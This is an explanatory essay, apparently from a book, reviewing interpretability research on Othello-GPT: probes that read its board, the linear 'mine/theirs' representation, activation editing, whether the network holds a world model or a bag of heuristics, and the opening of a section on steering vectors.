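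A written record of that opening is just "E3, D3". It doesn't mention E4 or D4, so a reader has to work out the flips to know the colours of the discs there.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer only on such records. They generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, assigned a token to each of the 60 playable squares, and trained the network to predict the next token. Each token started as a random vector, so the network started with no information about which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board. The games followed no strategy, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

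The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. The network can't have done this by memorizing games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

Kenneth Li describes the remaining puzzle with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an article for The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves. After many games, it starts calling out legal moves itself. Then someone finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. If a prankster rearranges the seeds and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, the crow must be using the seeds.

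### Finding the board and editing it

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small networks with a hidden layer.

About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong only 47% of the time. Probes on an untrained network are a stricter baseline, because even its activations carry some information about the moves. At their best layer, the linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 27.6% for an untrained network. The nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

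Li and colleagues then rearranged the seeds. They chose a square, decided what it should contain instead, and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported the new board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the new board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise restored some of the original information.

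If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's nine most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both scored against the edited board. In another 1,000 cases, they edited the network towards boards that no legal game could produce, and it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network had never been trained on a game that led to those boards, so it could hardly have learned which moves usually follow them.

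### The case for a nonlinear board

If a network stores a feature as a direction in activation space, a linear probe should be able to read it. Linear probes mostly failed to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but nonlinear probes succeeded, and edits made through them changed the network's moves as expected. Li and colleagues wrote that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

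In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave two possible explanations for this. The network might store the board nonlinearly and use it in that form, or it might store simpler features linearly, from which the nonlinear probe worked out the board. Nanda had expected the second but took the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first. A nonlinear representation would have overturned many of Nanda's beliefs about how networks work and made networks look much harder to reverse-engineer.

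In hindsight, the edits couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Adjusting activations through a probe changes whatever the probe reads. If the probe was combining simpler features, the edit could have changed those features, and the network would then have responded to them as usual.

Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* raises the related objection that a nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to compute the board itself. The network's activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and the probe might have learned to turn that list into a board. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers the objection. But training could have made the list of moves easier to read without making the network represent the board.

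Nanda reports that, before his result, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had "pre-registered" the prediction that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear. Finding a linear representation that the network used would support Olah's view and count against Wattenberg's.

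These predictions are poorly documented, though. Nanda learned of the discussion only after finding the result, introduces it with "I gather", and gives no date or probabilities. Olah's prediction, as Nanda reports it, also described the kind of thing to look for without specifying which simpler features the network stores.

### From colours to owners

Nanda found a linear representation of the board in March 2023, in a project that took about 20 hours. Li's group had released the network's weights, training data and code, so he only had to train new probes.

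Nanda began the search with two games that differed only in their last move, which determined whether a certain square was legal to play next. He copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones accounted for the difference. Copying a single neuron's activation in layer 5 recovered 75% of it. This neuron was active when one square held a white disc and the next square on the same diagonal held a black one, or the reverse, depending on whose turn it was.

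The neuron's behaviour makes sense once we describe the discs by owner. It responds when a square is empty, the next square along the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds a disc of the player about to move. This pattern makes the empty square a legal move, whichever colour is playing. Because the network predicts moves for both sides, "mine" and "theirs" are more useful categories than "black" and "white".

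In notes from the time, Nanda guessed, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". To test this, Nanda trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions, and the two probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions.

The arithmetic for a single square shows why one linear probe for colour had to fail. Suppose the square holds a disc. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour $s$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then $m$ times $t$:

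| Disc | To move | $m$ | $t$ | $s = mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If nobody flips the disc, its colour stays the same while $m$ changes sign at every move. Now suppose the network stores $m$ and $t$ as directions. A linear probe can compute any score of the form $am + bt + c$, and we want the score to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require

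$$a + b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

and adding these gives $c > 0$. The two white rows require

$$-a + b + c < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a - b + c < 0,$$

which gives $c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so a linear probe can't read the colour reliably however much data we train it on.

A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units. Write $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Then

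$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - t) - 1$$

gives the right colour in all four rows. Li's nonlinear probes had a hidden layer of just this kind. Nanda's guess was that they had learned to combine ownership with whose turn it was, though the post doesn't take one apart to check.

The linear probes had probably learned which squares were occupied and very little about the colour of the discs on them. A probe that always identified empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on about 53% of squares plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. Li's linear probes were right on just under 80%, and linear colour probes in later studies were right on about 75%.

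### Moving a disc with one vector

Nanda then wrote a paper with Andrew Lee and with Wattenberg. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested probes on every layer of Li's network:

| Method | What it predicts | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state for each square and move number | Black, white or empty | 61.8% |
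| Linear probe | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The linear probe for owners does slightly better than the nonlinear probe for colours. The paper also reports 34% to 37% accuracy for linear probes on an untrained network. This is a poor baseline, since always answering "empty" would do better, and Li's group got over 70% from untrained networks. The 61.8% accuracy from simple frequencies is a more useful baseline.

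Nanda and colleagues then repeated Li's editing test with the new directions, using the same error measure. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added a vector at each layer in the "mine" direction for that square. Their edit left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for Li's method and 2.72 for no edit. Adding a vector works as well as adjusting the activations step by step through a nonlinear probe, and it assumes much less.

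Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got almost the same probe results from a network they trained themselves, with accuracy of at most 75.8% for colours and 99.5% for owners. Their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers, edits had no effect on the next move, although probes were about as accurate there as in other layers. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the information by then. They also trained a one-layer network in which linear probes could read most of the board, but edits didn't change the moves as predicted. The probe results alone would not have shown that this network apparently doesn't use the board information.

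The network could still have kept a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests for one by removing the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new probe on what is left. Accuracy falls from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper treats as chance for three categories. There is apparently no second linear copy at that layer, but the new probe was also linear, so the test doesn't exclude a nonlinear copy.

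According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), earlier studies of chess-playing language models also found that linear probes work when pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" but not when they are labeled white and black.

The nonlinear probes had not impressed Mitchell, but Nanda's announcement changed her mind. She and some collaborators then tried to disprove the joint paper's claims and failed, which impressed her even more. She still doubts that a stored board amounts to a world model in the full sense, which is a separate question from whether the network stores the board linearly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also treats Nanda's work as having resolved the worry that the probe itself was computing the board.

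### How much of the board needs flips?

An accuracy of 99.6% is not decisive, because part of the board is easy to predict. Once a player has put a disc on a square, the square is never empty again, and many discs still have the colour they started with. A probe could therefore score quite well by reading only a list of who had moved where.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how well. He compares each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without looking at the network. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows, which for Othello is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the probe's score is the share of that gap it recovers:

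$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and a score of 1 means it recovers everything the description misses.

Garg took Li's released network and 1,000 new random games, and built the floor in three steps. None of them involves computing a flip:

| Information available | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
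|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 62% | 62% |
| Also the last four moves | 66% | 66% |
| Also who placed a disc on the square, and when | 80% | 81% |
| Linear probe on the network's activations | 74% | 99% |

The third row amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The linear probe for colours falls below it, with a score of −0.30, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for owners has an accuracy of 98.6%. With the rounded floor of 81%, its score is

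$$\frac{0.986 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.93,$$

and Garg reports 92% from the unrounded figures. The network therefore stores most of the effect of flips, and stores it linearly.

Garg checks this by giving a linear probe both the description and the activations. Adding the activations to the description leaves the probe's accuracy at 77% for colours but raises it from 81% to 99% for owners.

The nonlinear probe for colours recovers only 45% of the headroom in this analysis. This probably reflects how much data a nonlinear probe needs to learn to combine owner and turn, rather than a weakness in the result Li's group reported. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and reached 89% accuracy where Li's group had reached 98%. With the same floor, the original accuracy would recover roughly 90% of the headroom. The linear probe for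 owners was nearly perfect with the same small sample.

The 92% also depends on which simple description we allow. A description with rough rules for guessing flips would raise the floor and lower the score. Like any probe result, the score can't replace the editing experiments.

### Why this dispute had an answer

Olah and Wattenberg disagreed about something that a simple measurement could settle. If a weighted sum of activations gives the board, and adding a vector changes the moves to match, the network has a linear representation of the board and uses it. They didn't have to agree on what a goal is, and a short program can compute the correct board for every position, whereas the maze researchers had no program that could compute the mouse's goal.

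It also helped that Nanda used Li's network and the joint paper used Li's way of scoring edits, because Li's group would have found it hard to call the test unfair. Wattenberg helped write the paper that reported the linear representation. Researchers who had no part in the original dispute could check the result, and they still use the network. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, studies how it registers violations of the rules.

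The advance prediction made the result more informative. After Nanda's discovery, it seemed obvious that a network playing both sides should represent pieces as "mine" and "theirs", and supporters of the linear representation hypothesis could easily have said they had expected something like it. According to Nanda, Olah had said so before anyone knew the result. Nanda's own guess about turns was also risky, because the new probes could have failed within hours.

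But the experiment could more easily support the hypothesis than refute it. Finding a linear representation supported Olah's view, whereas if Nanda had given up after the weekend, Olah could reasonably have said that nobody had yet tried the right features. Each failed attempt would have made Wattenberg's view more plausible, but no single experiment could have established it.

The losing side was right that this network represents a disc's colour nonlinearly, as the arithmetic shows, and Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict Li's. The two papers describe different features of the same board. This makes it harder to say how far the result supports the general hypothesis, because its defenders can often replace a feature that looks nonlinear with a related one that looks linear.

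Wattenberg contributed an analogy for this point to the joint paper. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity the formula for gravity uses. The paper concludes that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

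For Othello, at least, the choice of feature could be tested. The "mine" direction had to work on games the probe had never seen, and adding it to the model's activations had to make the model predict moves that were legal on the edited board. Anyone who rescues the hypothesis elsewhere by proposing a different feature can run the same two tests.

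## Othello-GPT: a world model or a collection of rules?

After Nanda's result, both sides could accept that Othello-GPT stores the board linearly and uses it to choose moves. They still didn't know how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board.

A programmer could work out the board state with a short loop: place the new disc, look outwards from it in eight directions, flip the trapped discs, and repeat for the next move. The same code works anywhere on the board. A network could instead combine many local rules that are each right only sometimes but together are usually correct, which researchers call a bag of heuristics. Either method could produce a board representation that a linear probe can decode almost perfectly, so the experiments that settled the question of linearity don't show which method the network uses.

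### Rules for particular squares

In 2024, students in Nanda's training programme tried to reverse-engineer both steps. They studied individual neurons, the units inside each layer that become active when a weighted sum of their inputs is high enough.

One neuron near the start of the network follows a rule about four neighbouring squares. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the stored state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Here "theirs" means the player who has just moved, because it is now the opponent's turn. The shift is often right because a new disc at A4 often captures the discs beside it. Another neuron, one layer earlier, keeps this one inactive when B4 is empty.

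But the rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs. If B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, the neuron shifts the network's representation of the board in the wrong direction, and the network reaches the right answer only in later layers. The rule also doesn't apply to four squares in the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would.

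The case-study note on this neuron, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, proposes that many similar circuits together compute the state of the whole board. One example can't establish that, but the group had some indirect evidence. When they applied a probe to each layer in turn, the network's estimate for a square often rose and fell several times before settling, as we would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up. But they had trained the probe on a later layer, so its readings from the early layers may be inaccurate.

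They had more evidence about the step from board to moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The group treated each neuron as a detector that reports a pattern whenever its activation passes a threshold, and scored it with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The precision $P$ is the share of the neuron's detections that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of the pattern's occurrences that the neuron detects. A neuron that flags every position or only the easiest cases can't get a high score, and a score above 0.99 requires both $P$ and $R$ to be above 0.98.

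Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons each scored above 0.99 for a set of patterns that make the same move legal. In layers 4 to 6 alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons count, coverage rose to 90.6%.

The group then removed these neurons to measure their effect. In layers 3 to 6, removing one lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the others. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%. The neurons there seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because moves in the training games were chosen at random from all legal moves, so the network has to give each the same probability. Other neurons responded mostly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares can't be legal in the first few moves.

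The group's best guess was that the network has learned "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. Their two main findings don't support this guess equally. The A4 rule is a heuristic in the ordinary sense because it is sometimes wrong. A neuron that detects a legal pattern with an F1 score above 0.99 nearly implements the actual rule of the game for one square, and any program that lists legal moves has to check these patterns somehow. The 610 neurons are good evidence that the network doesn't reuse one mechanism across squares, but not that its mechanisms are unreliable.

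### What eight layers allow

A reader of the results doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the activations at move $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out the details, a transformer computes

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

Each layer can draw on earlier moves, but only on what the layer below computed for them. Othello-GPT mostly finishes computing the board around layer 5. At move 21, the finished board from move 20 is therefore available only from layer 6, too late to help compute the new one. The network has only eight layers, so it can't update one board sixty times in a row as a person can.

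This matters because the discs a move captures depend on who owns them, which depends on what previous moves captured. A component that calculated flips would need its own past outputs as inputs. The network has to use partly computed information about the past, which in Othello-GPT seems to be probably but not certainly true. The reader considered other ways to organise the work, such as computing the top half of the board first, but this would leave much of the network idle whenever a game stayed in one half. The reader also doubted that position-independent rules would save much, because the network would still have to apply them separately to every square in a single pass.

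If this is right, local rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. Finding them would then be evidence about how transformers have to compute the board state, but much weaker evidence that this one lacks a proper model of the game. The reader raised this only as a doubt, and nobody has shown that a more general method can't fit into eight layers.

Maar (2025), in *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model*, found a mechanism that fits the argument. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first four layers, some heads bring forward information about a disc's colour from an earlier move that flipped it. Different heads do this for different regions of the board.

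Maar also tried to identify all the neurons that respond when particular discs need flipping, and then removed all the others. The network no longer flipped discs correctly. This result counts against the simplest version of the bag-of-heuristics account, in which a few local rules are enough for each flip. The result isn't decisive, because Maar may have missed some of the rules.

### What the definitions make of these neurons

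Mitchell had accepted the linear result, but she does not think a readable board is enough to show a world model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a world model as causal, relevant to the agent's tasks, abstract rather than a large set of statistical associations, and easy for the agent to use. Othello-GPT meets the causal condition because editing the stored board changes its moves. The A4 neuron is evidence against abstraction because it is tied to particular squares, and the long list of pattern detectors does not look very compact.

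Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles, called epicycles, to other circles. She contrasts this with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system from which people can easily read off answers. A network with an abstract model should adapt to new situations, such as Othello on a 10-by-10 board. Othello-GPT can't be tested on that board as it stands, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. A short program written for an 8-by-8 board would fail too, but its programmer would only have to change a number or two, while the network would probably need hundreds of new neurons.

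Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a formal definition that leads to a different verdict. Let $W$ be the world, here an Othello game, and let $\alpha$ be the function that turns it into the network's input, the list of moves. Split the network into a first part $f_1$, which computes some internal activations, and a second part $f_2$, which turns those activations into predictions. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are simple functions $\varphi_1$ and $g$ such that

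$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

For Othello, $\varphi_1$ labels each square of the real board "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $g$ is a linear probe. The equation requires the labels that $g$ extracts from the activations to match those from $\varphi_1$, at least to a good approximation.

They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input, and "emergent" if none can read it from the output. Othello-GPT plausibly passes the first test because a list of moves doesn't show which discs were flipped, and the second because different boards can have the same legal moves. A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it predictably, which the editing experiments confirm for Othello-GPT.

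The A4 neuron doesn't change this verdict, because it belongs to $f_1$, which can be however messy under the definition. Most of the pattern detectors belong to $f_2$. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept this, writing that the network has a world model and also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". Even a giant table that listed the board for every sequence of moves would seem to count as a world model, provided the network then used the listed board to choose its moves.

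All three had worked on the original Othello paper, and they published the definition after the 2024 neuron study, so it's no surprise that Othello-GPT meets it. But the definition can still exclude a model. The one-layer network from Hazineh's group would apparently fail the causal condition, because its moves didn't respond to edits as predicted.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, define a world model more loosely as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. They trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, Bart, Mistral and Llama 2. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They then looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. For GPT-2 and Bart, the aligned activations had a cosine similarity of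 93.1%, where 100% would mean they pointed in exactly the same directions. Yuan and Søgaard consider their results much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

The alignment result is weaker than it looks. For that test, Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games, which chose an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time on random games. Models with such high error rates can hardly share an accurate representation of the board, so part of the similarity may come from something simpler, such as which squares are occupied. Even the models trained on all the games made more mistakes when producing two moves in a row, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%. The test also doesn't depend on how a model computes its activations, so seven bags of similar rules, each with its own A4 neuron, could align just as well as seven copies of a general algorithm.

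In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three kinds of understanding rather than give a yes-or-no answer. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents different appearances of one thing with a single internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts and tracks how they change, and principled understanding when it relies on a compact circuit instead of memorized facts. Othello-GPT's stored board fits state-of-the-world understanding well. The A4 neuron and the separate pattern detectors suggest that the network lacks a principled understanding of flipping, and nobody has found a compact circuit for it. Beckmann and Queloz expect sophisticated mechanisms to coexist with heuristics, so on their account the network can use local rules and still understand the state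 of the board.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng inferred from the Othello result that language models build world models, and from that he concluded, with qualifications, that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers*, a philosophical paper from 2026, is more careful about the word "understanding". It grants that the network itself uses its representation of the board, which is more than a correlation that only researchers can see. But this holds within Othello, and calling the representation a world model doesn't justify any wider claim.

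Li's group and Mitchell disagree about what counts as a world model, not about what any neuron does. Her definition covers how the network computes and uses the board, while theirs mainly covers what the network stores. The A4 neuron is therefore evidence against a world model under her definition but irrelevant under theirs.

### An automatic search for rules

The 2024 group had found the A4 rule by hand. In November 2025, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which two members of that group helped write, described a search through whole layers. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the last move, or the discs that move flipped. No path through a tree could have more than four questions.

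In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced neurons like these with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

They also ran a more specific test. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row. They removed the neurons that respond to one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other:

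| Effect on the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons they removed | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, without the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly carry out some of the computation that their trees describe. But even in the most favourable comparison, the probability of the move collapsed in fewer than one in twelve cases. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves, and that rules coexist with more distributed computation.

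The trees take the board as input, so a neuron that matches a tree is applying a rule to the board rather than to the list of moves. Trees given the board that probes read from the network did about as well as trees given the true board. We would expect this from a network that first builds a board and then checks it for legal moves, so the 913 neurons fit a world model as well as they fit a bag of heuristics.

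The neurons that follow simple rules are also concentrated in layers 5 and 6, after the network has computed most of the board state. The two views differ most about the earlier layers, where the evidence for local rules is thinner. Some neurons there might follow rules too long for the decision trees, since a tree with four questions can't express a rule with five conditions.

### Two games in one network

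Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied what happens when one network has to learn two games. They trained eight-layer transformers on 20 million random games from each of two rule sets. Besides ordinary Othello, they used three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player can move next to any disc of their own.
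- Iago has the rules of ordinary Othello, but with the tokens for the squares scrambled.

The networks largely shared one stored board across games instead of learning a separate one for each. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between ordinary Othello and Iago, the similarity was only 0.03, but applying a single rotation to all the directions in a layer raised it to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment. Chawla and colleagues also edited the stored board for NoMidFlip and DelFlank using directions from ordinary Othello, and these edits worked nearly as well as edits using each variant's own directions.

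Sharing a board creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different positions. In the network that learned ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, part of layer 4 marks the squares on which the two games disagree, and an attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit before any move had revealed which game was being played. Without steering, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. This share rose to 68% with steering towards ordinary Othello and fell to 1% with steering towards NoMidFlip.

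When a sequence of moves could have come from either ordinary Othello or DelFlank, the network that had learned both games mostly represented the ordinary board. Layer-5 probes read that board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Few games stay ambiguous for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 could still be ordinary Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. The network seems to commit to one game early when tracking both would rarely help.

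These results show some of the abstraction Mitchell asks for, because the stored board isn't tied to one set of flipping rules or one set of names for the squares. Separate, unrelated boards for each game would have counted against a world model. But the networks were trained on millions of games of each kind, so they didn't have to adapt to an unfamiliar one. The experiments also leave open how the network computes flips, since it could use a bag of local rules and still store the results in a shared board.

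Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game. This is close to the definition Li's group uses, but someone who prefers Mitchell's definition could accept all their numerical results without calling the representation a world model. Chawla and colleagues also tested only one size of network, with two games in equal proportions.

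### Learning something new about the board

A network that has learned the board should easily learn new facts that depend on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test a network's inductive bias.

They assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labelled examples. They then looked at its answers for other sequences of moves, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. If the network generalizes by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer every time, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different answers. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the board after sequence $x$ and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's answer after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are

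$$R = \Pr\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\right),$$

$$S = 1 - \Pr\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\right),$$

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. They ran the test on five kinds of network, with and without earlier training on Othello moves:

| Network | Same board, same answer: without → with Othello training | Different boards, different answers: without → with Othello training |
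|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

Training on Othello made four of the networks more consistent about identical boards, but it didn't help the transformer. All five became worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards with the same legal moves. A further comparison supported this, as the networks gave more similar answers for boards that shared their legal moves than for boards that didn't. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the whole board, the result often had some squares wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out which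 moves are legal, and cite the 2024 neuron study in support.

They found a similar pattern in astronomy, which makes Mitchell's comparison with epicycles more literal. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

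The Othello scores are evidence against the strong claim that learning to predict moves makes the board the natural basis for whatever the network learns next, but they are weaker evidence that the network doesn't store the board. A probe that is right on 99% of squares would get all 64 right in only about $0.99^{64} \approx 53\%$ of positions if its errors were independent, so a network can store the board very well and still often get a square wrong. The random labels may also unfairly lower the score for telling boards apart if a network stores the board square by square, because it would tend to give similar answers for boards that differ in one or two squares.

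Vafa and colleagues also trained their own transformer, with 12 layers instead of the original Othello-GPT's eight. The debate would be easier to follow if someone ran the same test on the released weights that Nanda and the 2024 group studied.

The results also bear on the argument about depth, because RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, which process one move at a time and can carry their finished result forward to the next. If the transformer's inability to do this were the only obstacle to learning the board properly, recurrent networks should have done much better. The RNN did better than the transformer at telling boards apart but worse at treating identical boards alike, and the LSTM did worse on both. But the test measures how networks learn new tasks, not how they compute flips, so a recurrent network might still contain a general flipping procedure.

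### Which results could decide it

A network that relies on a stored board should make the same predictions whenever two orders of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move. If it doesn't, that is evidence against a world model under any of the definitions. *From States to Dynamics* recounts a 2024 study by Vafa and others that found such a failure in a network trained on real championship games. After one opening, the network predicted a move that it rejected after another opening leading to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. A network trained on random games did not have the same problem.

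Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether the network learns to represent the board reliably. The training data also matter, though it's hard to tell which aspect of them is responsible. Random games cover a much wider range of positions than expert games, but Li's group also had far more of them, about 20 million compared with about 140,000 championship games.

Othello-GPT's mistakes could also be informative. If it depends on local rules, it should go wrong mainly in unusual positions where many rules fail at once. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with its tiny error rate for top predictions, since the most probable move can still be legal. The increase fits the bag-of-heuristics explanation, since more discs have changed color by then, but a general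 procedure with small errors could also produce it.

Passes are a harder test. When a player has no legal move, the other player moves again, but the list of moves doesn't record the pass, so the network has to infer it from the board. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. A network that assumed the players always alternate should do worse, although passes tend to happen late, when few squares are empty. But the error rate after a pass is more than twenty times the overall rate, which suggests that the network handles this rare case less reliably than a short program would.

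The 2024 group planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they discovered. If the rebuilt network made the same moves and the same mistakes, a general algorithm would have little left to explain. A component that flips discs correctly anywhere on the board would be strong evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account. The closest anyone has reported are Maar's attention heads, each of which handles its own region of the board.

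## Steering vectors in language models

Nanda and colleagues changed a network's internal representation of an Othello board by adding a vector to its activations, and Turner's maze team made a mouse ignore cheese by subtracting one. In 2022 and 2023, several groups used similar steering vectors on language models. The shared testbed here is a technique rather than one trained network, and researchers from rival frameworks have used it, in one case as co-authors.

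### Making a vector from two prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe a very simple recipe. Pick two prompts that differ mainly in the property you want to change, such as "Love" and "Hate". Run the model on each, record the activations going into one chosen layer, and subtract the second set from the first. Then run the model on the user's prompt, add a multiple of the difference at the same layer, and let the later layers finish as usual:

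$$v = h_\ell(p_+) - h_\ell(p_-), \qquad h'_\ell(x) = h_\ell(x) + c\,v.$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations entering layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two contrasting prompts, and $c$ sets the steering strength.

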